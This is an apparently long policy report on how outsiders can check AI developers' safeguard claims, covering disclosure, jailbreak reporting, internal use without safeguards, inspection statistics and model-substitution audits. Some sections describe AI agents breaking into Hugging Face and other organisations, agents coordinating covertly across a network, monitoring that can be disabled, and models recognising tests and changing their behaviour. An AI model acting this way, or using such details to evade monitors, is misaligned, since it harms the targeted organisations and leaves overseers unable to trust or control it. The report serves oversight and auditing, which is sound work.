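Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass rigorous safety certification, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. But safety engineering generally aims for a low, bounded failure rate, because nobody can prove that a physical object will never break. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory has since cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade, though no particular bridge is guaranteed to stand. Regulators can express such limits as a curve showing how many accidents of each size society will accept per year.

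Tegmark would apply the same principle to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). He would make it illegal to build such AI without quantitative safety bounds, just as companies cannot sell drugs without them.

Some bounds on failure rates come from experience alone. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely probably fails less than once per million miles. At the usual 95% confidence, the upper limit is about three failures per million miles. That limit holds only if conditions stay the same, but other drivers might, for example, become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars.

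Developers could give bounds like these for a model's mistakes in ordinary use. Misuse is different because attackers deliberately look for weaknesses. A bound on misuse would have to specify the attacker's resources, for example at most a 1% chance that a skilled team with $1 million gets usable help with a weapon. Testers could refute that claim by repeatedly getting such help on a smaller budget, but if they failed, a cleverer team might still succeed.

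## Why would developers keep their techniques secret?

Without a mathematical guarantee, outsiders have to judge a safeguard on evidence, and most of that evidence belongs to the company that built it. Developers usually say what kinds of safeguards they use but disclose much less about how well the safeguards work.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Eight companies listed the safeguards they had added in post-training. Five explained which risk each safeguard was for, and only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence of how well the safeguards worked. No company released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat its safeguard tests. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but the comparison is rough because more than half the questions were new and half as many companies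 submitted their own reports.

Developers disclose most in research papers. Anthropic's papers on its classifiers describe their design, computing requirements and test results in detail. Documents about finished products can be much vaguer. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks to "new robustness safety training techniques", which is too vague for a regulator to examine.

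Companies also remove material from the reports they do publish. Anthropic redacted an entire appendix of its February 2026 risk report, including the appendix's title. In an earlier report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, Anthropic said it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it.

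### Would the details help an attacker?

Knowing how a safeguard works saves an attacker time. People in computer security have long argued about whether the owner should therefore hide the design. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military ciphers, proposed what people now call Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

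Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but they consider it a mistake to depend on secrecy. Fewer people examine a secret design, so its flaws last longer, and a company that relied on the secret has little protection left once the secret leaks. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) argues that secrecy does little to protect machine learning models in particular, because insiders can leak a model and attackers can build an imitation that often shares its weaknesses.

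The key to a cipher is a random number. The closest equivalents in a safeguard are the threshold at which a classifier blocks an answer, its training examples, and the instructions given to any monitoring model. A developer following Kerckhoffs's principle would keep these secret and publish the rest.

A classifier's threshold and training examples make poor keys. A cipher's key is practically impossible to guess, but a threshold between 0 and 1, set to two decimal places, has only about a hundred possible values, and attackers learn a little about it from each refusal. They can also guess roughly what the training examples look like, because customers need to know which subjects are forbidden. A company can replace a leaked key in seconds, but to replace leaked training examples it has to write new ones and retrain the classifier. The new classifier enforces the same rules, so it may well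 share some of the old one's weaknesses.

Hall and colleagues also argue that because developers train AI systems to score well on some measure, people who know the measure can find ways to satisfy it without doing what it was meant to reward. They see no good parallel for this in ordinary security.

Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) go further in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, arguing that openness can currently favour attackers. Publishing software helps its defenders because they can easily fix the bugs that outsiders find. Language models can't be patched as simply and robustly, and a lasting fix would probably require retraining. The argument is strong for open-weight models, which run without the developer's filters, but weaker for hosted products, where the company can add or retrain a classifier without changing the main model. Anthropic did this after Amazon's researchers got past Fable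 5's safeguards.

If disclosure seriously weakened safeguards, the most open companies should be the easiest to attack. The table shows how many of the index's five questions about model safeguards each company answered adequately in 2025, alongside Timm and colleagues' 2026 estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, excluding biology.

| Developer | Safeguard disclosures, out of 5 | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
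|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | over $14,200 |
| OpenAI | 4 | over $14,200 |
| Google | 2 | $307 to $581 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0 | $102 to $206 |

Four companies are too few to prove much, and the disclosures concern older models. The most likely explanation is that companies that work hard on safeguards have more to report. But the figures don't support the idea that a company must disclose nothing to be secure.

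### Keeping secrets from the model

When the danger is a model's own unsanctioned conduct, developers have reason to hide details of their monitoring from the model, which may learn about it from its training data or a web search. According to the blog rud.is (2026), Anthropic admits in its August 2026 risk report that its monitoring misses some agent activity and can be disabled in simple ways. The company described these weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and future training data.

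Kerckhoffs had no reason to consider this case, since an army does not choose what its enemy reads. A developer largely chooses what its model reads, at least during training, so it has a good reason to keep a weakness secret until the company has fixed the problem. But secrecy is a poor substitute for a fix, because a capable agent could discover a simple weakness on its own.

### Competitors and lawsuits

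A better safeguard can be a commercial advantage. A classifier that refuses fewer harmless requests makes a product more pleasant to use, and one that needs less computing makes it cheaper to run. Yet Anthropic published its cheapest classifier design, so a company can decide not to protect that advantage. Openness can also attract customers. The three highest scorers in Wan and colleagues' index (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products.

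Developers protecting a commercial advantage have a reason to hide their methods, but much less reason to hide their results. A rival who learns that a classifier misses one harmful request in a thousand still doesn't know how to build the classifier.

Developers also worry about distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. This gives them a reason to restrict what a model shows users, especially its written reasoning. When OpenAI launched its o1 model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the raw reasoning, so outsiders cannot read the text that OpenAI's monitors examine. But nobody can copy a model from a description of its filters, so distillation does not justify keeping the filters secret.

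Wan and colleagues cite copyright lawsuits as a reason developers keep their training data secret. If a company publishes its data, anyone can search it for their own work, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. This secrecy also makes safeguards harder to verify, because an outsider cannot fully check whether a developer removed dangerous biological information from the training data without seeing the data.

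Reports about risk create a different legal problem. AI Frontiers cites legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of its model's dangers could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A company may therefore be safer in court if it never investigates a problem. Evidence of careful testing could equally help its defence, but the company's lawyers cannot know beforehand how a court will treat it.

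### Silence about jailbreaks

The same fear may explain why some companies do not want to hear about jailbreaks. An AI Frontiers article found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the article, emailed Grok's developer evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted proof that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

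OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports about jailbreaks that elicit help with weapons of mass destruction, but only from researchers who have joined a programme by admission and signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss even flaws it has already fixed without its consent. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher whose attack also works on a rival's model may therefore be unable to warn the rival.

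Some secrecy about jailbreaks is necessary, because criminals could use one before the company fixes it. Security researchers traditionally waited a few months before publishing for this reason. Permanent silence is harder to defend. Zingg and colleagues point out that a slightly altered version of an attack may still work after a patch, which is a reason to withhold the exact prompts, as AI Frontiers would also do. But the public could still learn that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the company took to fix it.

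Researchers who stay outside these programmes have little legal protection. Trying to get harmful answers out of a model breaks the developers' usage policies, and companies' promises not to take action against good-faith security research may not cover jailbreaks. Hall and colleagues report that some AI researchers have had to redact parts of their findings. They compare this with the early years of computer security, when companies often made legal threats against people who reported flaws.

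Anthropic's newer programme for finding jailbreaks in Fable 5 shows that a company can use looser terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it after settling the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. The programme pays nothing. AI Frontiers attributes the programme's openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic set it up after the US government restricted access to the model.

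### What the law lets companies withhold

US federal law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A monitor's instructions or a classifier's training examples could easily qualify. The protection ends when the company publishes the information, so a cautious lawyer will advise against publishing anything that might be valuable later. A rival who works out the same technique independently is free to use it. The law also shields employees who reveal a secret to a government official in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law.

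Disclosure laws allow such secrets. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but lets them make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full text for five years. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers publish summaries that omit details that are commercially sensitive or would undermine a safeguard if published, while regulators receive fuller documents.

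These exceptions are reasonable, but the company is the first to decide what to remove, and readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company's reputation. Anthropic had one of its Claude models review part of its August 2026 risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review criticised the company for redacting a whole incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair.

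Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on confidential disclosure. This may give regulators more information and the public less.

### Should a company give a good technique to its rivals?

The best argument for sharing techniques is that attackers can switch to whichever capable product has the weakest safeguards. Strong safeguards seem to take a year or more of testing, and a company that received a working method from a rival could skip much of it.

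One argument against sharing is that a company may invest less in safety research if its rivals get the results free. Sharing could also weaken security, because if every developer used the same classifier, a jailbreak that defeated it once might work everywhere. Companies could reduce that danger by sharing the design and training their own classifiers on different examples, though the classifiers would probably still have some weaknesses in common.

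Competition law gives developers little reason to keep most jailbreaks secret. US law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include a joint decision to delay new models or refuse certain customers, even if the motive was safety. Telling a rival about a jailbreak involves no such agreement. In 2014 the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, and the same reasoning should apply to most jailbreaks.

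Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some information under an agreement signed in March 2025. The agreement covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, says that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols" through a system that protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. In a May 2026 brief, the Forum still called for clearer legal protections for companies that share voluntarily.

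Outsiders cannot tell from these descriptions whether a member has ever given another a complete working technique. AI Frontiers recommends that the forum publish how much its members use the system. The forum also leaves out some of the companies that most need help. Neither xAI nor DeepSeek belonged to it when Wan and colleagues compiled their index, and both companies' models later did badly in FAR.AI's tests. The forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, which would probably prevent more misuse than would more sharing among companies that already have good safeguards.

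### Checking what nobody can publish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that many safety details should stay confidential, but that independent auditors should still see them. For example, a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under similar terms.

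METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done something like this. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and commented publicly on both the argument and the redactions. After seeing non-public material for another review, METR (2026) initially concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The public could learn of that disagreement without seeing the confidential material. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report and did not.

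Inspectors would still be needed even if developers published everything. Zingg and colleagues point out that when a developer releases a model's weights, training data and code, users still cannot confirm that the weights came from that data and code. Training does not produce identical results each time, and few organisations could afford to repeat it. A published description of a classifier does not show that the company has switched it on.

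Secrecy makes the inspector's report harder to use. He might confirm that a company runs the technique it described to him in confidence, but a reader who doesn't know the technique cannot judge how well it works. A regulator could partly solve this by having the company publish which requests its safeguard must block, how often it may fail and what kind of attacker it must withstand, while showing the method only to the inspector.

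## Are announced safeguards always switched on?

Announced safeguards are not always switched on. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged running models internally without safeguards that their customers' versions have. Public products have had gaps too, though the developers dispute some of them. Whether a gap breaks a promise depends on what the developer promised, including any exceptions it announced.

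### What developers have promised

Developers make most of these promises in frontier safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such policies. In all twelve, the developer promises some protection against misuse of its deployed models. Nine include conditions for holding back a launch, and eight include conditions for halting development.

Some of these promises are much firmer than others. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model it rates High in a dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For the next level, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. The policy from xAI lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which commits it to very little.

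Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". This promise is unusually specific, but only someone with access to the original classifiers for comparison could test it.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026 the company narrowed its commitments to what it will do regardless of its rivals, and separated these from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. It argues that if careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace. This is a reasonable argument, but the change leaves outsiders with fewer commitments to hold Anthropic to.

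### Five claims in one

A developer that says a safeguard is deployed is making five claims:

1. The model people use is the model the developer tested.
2. The safeguard is active.
3. It covers every deployment surface and every user.
4. It stays on over time.
5. It works as well as the developer says.

Coverage can matter more than quality. If route i receives a share s_i of all harmful requests and its safeguards miss a share m_i of those, the share missed overall is

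s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + … + sₙmₙ

Suppose 80% of harmful requests arrive through an app whose classifier misses 1% of them, and the other 20% arrive through a developer interface that has no classifier. If nothing else stops those, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.8%. Cutting the classifier's miss rate to 0.1% would reduce the overall rate only to 20.08%. An attacker who knew about the gap would send every request through the developer interface.

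### The model tested and the model used

A model's behaviour depends on the instructions and software around it as well as on its weights, so testing the right weights is not enough. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions. A test of ChatGPT would therefore reveal little about how safely the same model behaves in a bare research environment.

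A company can also submit one model for testing and release another. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and released a different version for download. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The ranking did not measure safety, but a developer could do the same with a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

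### Switched off inside the company

In September 2026 Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside AI companies may not have gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Chan said running models without cyber safeguards was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, but that he did not name one.

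The companies had already described cases in which safeguards were off. In July, OpenAI (2026) said it had "intentionally not enabled" its deployment safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the Claude models that broke into three organisations' systems also ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the models' actions.

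Both companies deliberately turned the safeguards off to measure the most their models could do. Anthropic calls this standard for cybersecurity tests. Measuring a model's full abilities is a good reason to remove a classifier that blocks hacking, but a much weaker reason to go without monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts staff does not stop the model from showing its abilities. OpenAI was already monitoring models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests.

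OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company has improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident.

An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. The safeguard was on and raised the alarm, so checking that it was active would have found nothing wrong.

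Staff may also run a model with weaker protection by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company is building controls to prevent this, which suggests that its staff could previously do so. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate research in key fields, the industry adopt controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the rules for internal use. But Anthropic does not promise to adopt such controls unilaterally.

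### Different rules for different users

A public model may also have different safeguards depending on how people access it. In 2024 journalists used developer interfaces to test how chatbots answered questions about elections. According to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, two companies said the journalists had not seen the safeguards because they used these interfaces. Anthropic said that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first, and that it hoped to improve the developer version later. While such a gap lasts, a voting guide built on the developer interface has less protection than the chatbot, and the guide's users have no easy way to know.

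A good test score does not show whether a model's added safeguards are on everywhere the model is available. In 2026, Anthropic ran simulated attempts to manipulate public opinion and found that two of its models responded appropriately 90% and 94% of the time. It says the deployed models also have additional monitoring and a standing instruction. A regulator would need to know whether that instruction also applies on the developer interface, where outside programmers usually write their own.

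Developers deliberately weaken safeguards for vetted biologists and security specialists, and Anthropic's policy expressly allows such exemptions for trusted users. Outside evaluators and some early-access partners also get models with reduced cyber safeguards. An inspector who finds an account with its classifier off must therefore check who the developer has exempted, and why, before calling it a violation. Measurements of how well a classifier works on public traffic would not cover the exempt accounts.

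### A promise with two readings

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own policy required. The group argued that this also broke a California law that requires large developers to follow their published policies. OpenAI disputes that it violated the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

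OpenAI had installed safeguards against misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used classifiers to send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. The complaint concerned separate safeguards against unsanctioned conduct by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said the policy required these safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity, a rating GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to receive.

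OpenAI replied that it did not need the extra safeguards. It called the wording of its policy "ambiguous" and said the requirement applied only to a model that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests.

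Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the policy did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the launch. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the complaint was still an allegation when Nolan reported it.

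OpenAI treated its two uncertainties differently. It says in the model's system card that it applied the High cybersecurity rating without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. When it lacked a definitive test of independence, it concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary. OpenAI may have been right about the model, but the critics have a good case that a company should not decide what its own safety rule means in the document that announces the product.

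OpenAI did not claim to have installed the extra safeguards, so this dispute was about what it had promised, and inspecting its servers would not have resolved it. A regulator can check whether a company has kept a promise only if the wording makes clear when the promise applies.

### Mistakes, quiet weakening and deception

A developer may wrongly believe that a protection is working. Anthropic, for example, tries not to reward or penalise a model's written reasoning during training, because this could teach the model to hide what it is thinking. In 2026 it discovered that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to reward or penalise that reasoning. It froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system.

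Honest mistakes are the easiest gaps to fix because the developer also wants to find them and will usually help an inspector. Automated checks and good records can catch many of them, but people can still overrule a correct warning. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms.

Quiet weakening is different because the developer knows about the change but draws little attention to it. In May 2025, according to Anthropic's policy log (2026), the company amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the people its security standard had to stop. Before then, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The company called this a "minor revision". Eight days later it first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4. This is a mild example, because Anthropic published the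 change and the standard concerns theft of a model's weights, not the model's behaviour.

A developer can also respond to a missed requirement by relaxing it. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work. The change may well have improved the evaluations, but it also doubled the time a new danger could go unnoticed.

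A developer can weaken a classifier in a way that is very hard to notice. If the developer raises the score at which the classifier blocks an answer from 0.5 to 0.7, users will get fewer refusals, but the developer can still truthfully say that the classifier is on. An inspector who visits once may see nothing unusual. To detect the change, the inspector needs the earlier settings or results from the same test run before and after the change.

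Monitoring can also weaken over time. Some business customers disliked Anthropic's rule that it would keep their Fable 5 data for monitoring. The Stack reports that with Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting them store the data in their own cloud systems, under their own retention policies. Anthropic announced the change, and its systems can still monitor the data. But if a customer keeps records for only a few days, detecting misuse spread over several weeks may be impossible.

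Deliberate deception is the hardest to detect, because the developer can prepare for the inspection. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 notice of violation, the cars' software used steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to recognise an official emissions test. It turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them in ordinary driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

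Researchers exposed the difference by testing the cars in conditions that did not trigger the software's test detection. In 2013 a team from West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory, but on the road one of them emitted up to 35 times the limit.

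After the road tests showed high emissions, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulator found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after California and federal regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

None of the AI cases above shows a developer rigging its safeguards to recognise an inspector, but a dishonest one could do so more easily than Volkswagen. Volkswagen's software was in cars that anyone could buy and examine, whereas an AI developer keeps its software on its own servers and sees which account sent each request. It could apply a stricter classifier to a regulator's account than to everyone else's. A model that recognises tests could also behave better during them without anyone at the company intending it, so even an honest developer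 might not know.

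## What can outsiders learn by testing the public product?

Anyone can test a chatbot's safeguards by opening an account and asking for something forbidden. This is a black-box test, in which the tester sees only what goes into the system and what comes out. GAO got attack plans from four chatbots this way, but it needed only one failure from each. A regulator would need to do more testing to confirm a developer's claim that, for example, its safeguards fail on at most one in 10,000 serious requests for help with a biological weapon.

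### Running an inspection

The inspector first writes requests for every kind of help the claim covers. These requests have to be new, because a company can prepare for published ones. The inspector also adds harmless questions on the same subjects, as Artificial Analysis does for its index, because a product that refused everything would otherwise pass.

He then opens ordinary accounts on every channel he can reach, such as the app, the developer interface and each cloud reseller, and sends the same mix of requests through each. He records the date and channel of every answer and, for refusals, whether the model wrote the refusal or the software around it blocked the request. Whoever grades the answers should not know which channel they came from.

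The inspector also has to repeat the test, because a safeguard that was working may later be off. If a company switches one off for three days and the inspector tests on one day in every thirty, he has a 10% chance of noticing. Daily tests would catch it, but they are practical only if each one is small.

### How many clean tests are enough?

The usual 95% upper bound on a failure rate is the value of p at which the chance of n clean random tests, (1 − p)^n, drops to 5%:

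(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

To support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000, the inspector needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If he finds one failure, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, so he needs about 47,000 tests in total.

A rule that required 30,000 clean tests would often reject good products. A product that fails once in 20,000 requests fails half as often as the claim allows, but it would get through 30,000 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. If the inspector instead ran 200,000 tests and allowed up to 12 failures, he would have the same confidence in the products he passed, and this one would pass 79% of the time.

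The tests also have to be separate random draws. If the inspector writes 300 requests and sends each a hundred times, he learns how the product handles those 300 but very little about other requests. Each deployment surface needs its own sample too. If he divides 30,000 clean tests equally among five surfaces, he can only say that each surface fails less than once in 2,000 requests.

Grading 30,000 answers at one a minute would take a person 500 hours, so the inspector will probably use an automated judge. FAR.AI's judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes. At that rate, he would get about 690 false alarms, and experts would have to check every flagged answer to find perhaps three successful attacks. The same judge missed 23.6% of successful attacks, which would raise the number of clean tests he needs to about 39,000.

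Even a perfect test result only limits the estimated rate of failure in ordinary use, because an attacker who finds one rare phrasing that works can use it every time. The inspector can hire skilled attackers to look for such phrasings, which will show him how much effort a break took but won't give him a failure rate.

### Is it the model that the developer tested?

An interface may serve a different model from the one its provider advertises, for instance because a smaller model costs less to run. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, detect this by comparing two sets of text. The auditor sends the same prompts to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model and collects several answers to each. A similarity score counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt match. The auditor then calculates

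average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If one model wrote both sets, its answers should be about as similar between the sets as within them, so the result should be close to zero. To judge whether a result is suspiciously large, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate it after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result at least as large as the original, he concludes that the models differ.

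Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a watermarked or quantised model (one stored with less precise weights to save computing). It also detected light retraining more than half the time, even when the retraining data was computer code, unrelated to the prompts. If a developer quietly retrained a model to refuse less, the change might therefore leave traces in the model's answers on unrelated subjects.

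Researchers audited 31 commercial interfaces, run by nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had published, some by more than a different model's answers would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference does not prove dishonesty, because providers' software can also change the answers.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried such tests against a provider that wants to avoid detection. Asking a model what it is did not work, because the provider can instruct it to give another name. Software trained to recognise models by their style did little better than guessing at telling quantised versions from the originals, with accuracy close to 50%. When the provider sent only 20% of requests to a quantised substitute, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the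 provider about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider.

The best evidence came from log probabilities, which show how likely each token was under the model. These are sensitive even to quantisation, but the provider has to release them and the auditor needs his own copy of the model for comparison. In March 2025 OpenAI's interface gave them for up to 20 tokens at each position, and Anthropic's gave none. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method works reliably against a determined provider. Research continues on mixed traffic, where only some answers come from a substitute model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a low-cost test, tried on 16 models, that also estimates the share of substituted answers.

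Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT, so *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared unofficial resellers with the developer's official interface. It found, for example, that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave measurably different answers. But this method assumes that the official interface serves the model the developer claims, which is what a regulator needs to check. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing an interface's answers with its earlier ones, which would reveal a change since the first sample. A regulator could also keep answers from the version that government testers examined before launch and compare the public product's answers with those.

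### Would the same tests notice a missing filter?

A comparison based on Wikipedia passages would probably miss a filter, because a filter that never triggers leaves the answers unchanged. Anthropic's newest classifiers refuse about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, there is a 12% chance that a filter would refuse at least one of 250 ordinary requests.

The inspector should instead send requests that the filter ought to block. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, over 95% of jailbreak attempts were blocked with classifiers on and 14% with them off. At those rates, about one attempt in 20 would get through with the classifiers on, and about 17 in 20 with them off. Twenty requests a day on each surface would be enough to notice that such a filter was no longer running, and would be far less work than measuring how well it works.

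Harmless questions close to the forbidden area can work better for this than plainly harmful requests, which the model may refuse whether or not there is a filter. If an inspector sends Fable harmless virology questions and stops seeing the notice that it has switched models, he has learned, without attacking the system, that something has changed.

An inspector can also use borderline questions to detect an unannounced change in a classifier's threshold. If the classifier blocked 60% of 200 such questions in one month and 40% in the next, the drop would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But the developer may have improved the classifier, as Anthropic did when it retrained its biology classifier to cause fewer false alarms. The inspector therefore also needs to send harmful requests to see whether the classifier still blocks them.

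Outsiders can barely detect monitoring that only alerts staff. A tester can behave suspiciously and wait for the company to close his account, as happened in some of GAO's tests. If nothing happens, he can't tell whether the monitor is off, missed him or sent an alert that nobody acted on.

### When the developer recognises the tester

A dishonest developer could pass all these tests by giving the inspector stricter safeguards than its customers get. It could recognise the inspector's account, particularly if a government office pays for it or all its questions are about weapons. It could also recognise the questions themselves. Cai and colleagues describe a provider whose software compares each request with known test questions, then sends matches to the genuine model and all other requests to a cheaper one.

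New requests and ordinary accounts make it harder for a developer to treat tests differently from normal use. The inspector can also send similar requests from an account the developer knows is his and from accounts it doesn't. If the safeguards block much more from the known account, he has caught the developer giving tests special treatment, in roughly the way road tests caught Volkswagen.

However, good safeguards make covert testing harder. If a company closes an account after five alarms and every harmful request raises one, the inspector needs 6,000 accounts to make 30,000 requests. If the company also checks identity documents, he would need thousands of false identities. The company could exempt his accounts from bans, but then it would know which accounts were his and could apply stricter safeguards to them. A sensible compromise would be to run the large test from exempt accounts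 and compare the results with those from a few hundred covert requests.

Covert testing also needs legal protection, because it usually breaks the developer's terms of service. Legislators could authorise a regulator to test covertly and protect independent researchers who report what they find in good faith. They could not reasonably forbid companies from closing suspicious accounts, because doing so is a safeguard.

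### When the model recognises the test

The model may detect that it is being tested even if nobody at the company recognises the inspector. OpenAI says that models have become better at detecting tests, and that this can distort measurements of their safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones in this ability, after showing almost none a few months earlier. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional.

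*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, November 2026) studied agents that met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, and compared their decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas the obvious fear is that models behave well only while someone is testing them.

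A model's belief about the purpose of a test seemed to matter more than whether it recognised that it was being tested. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or a false one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

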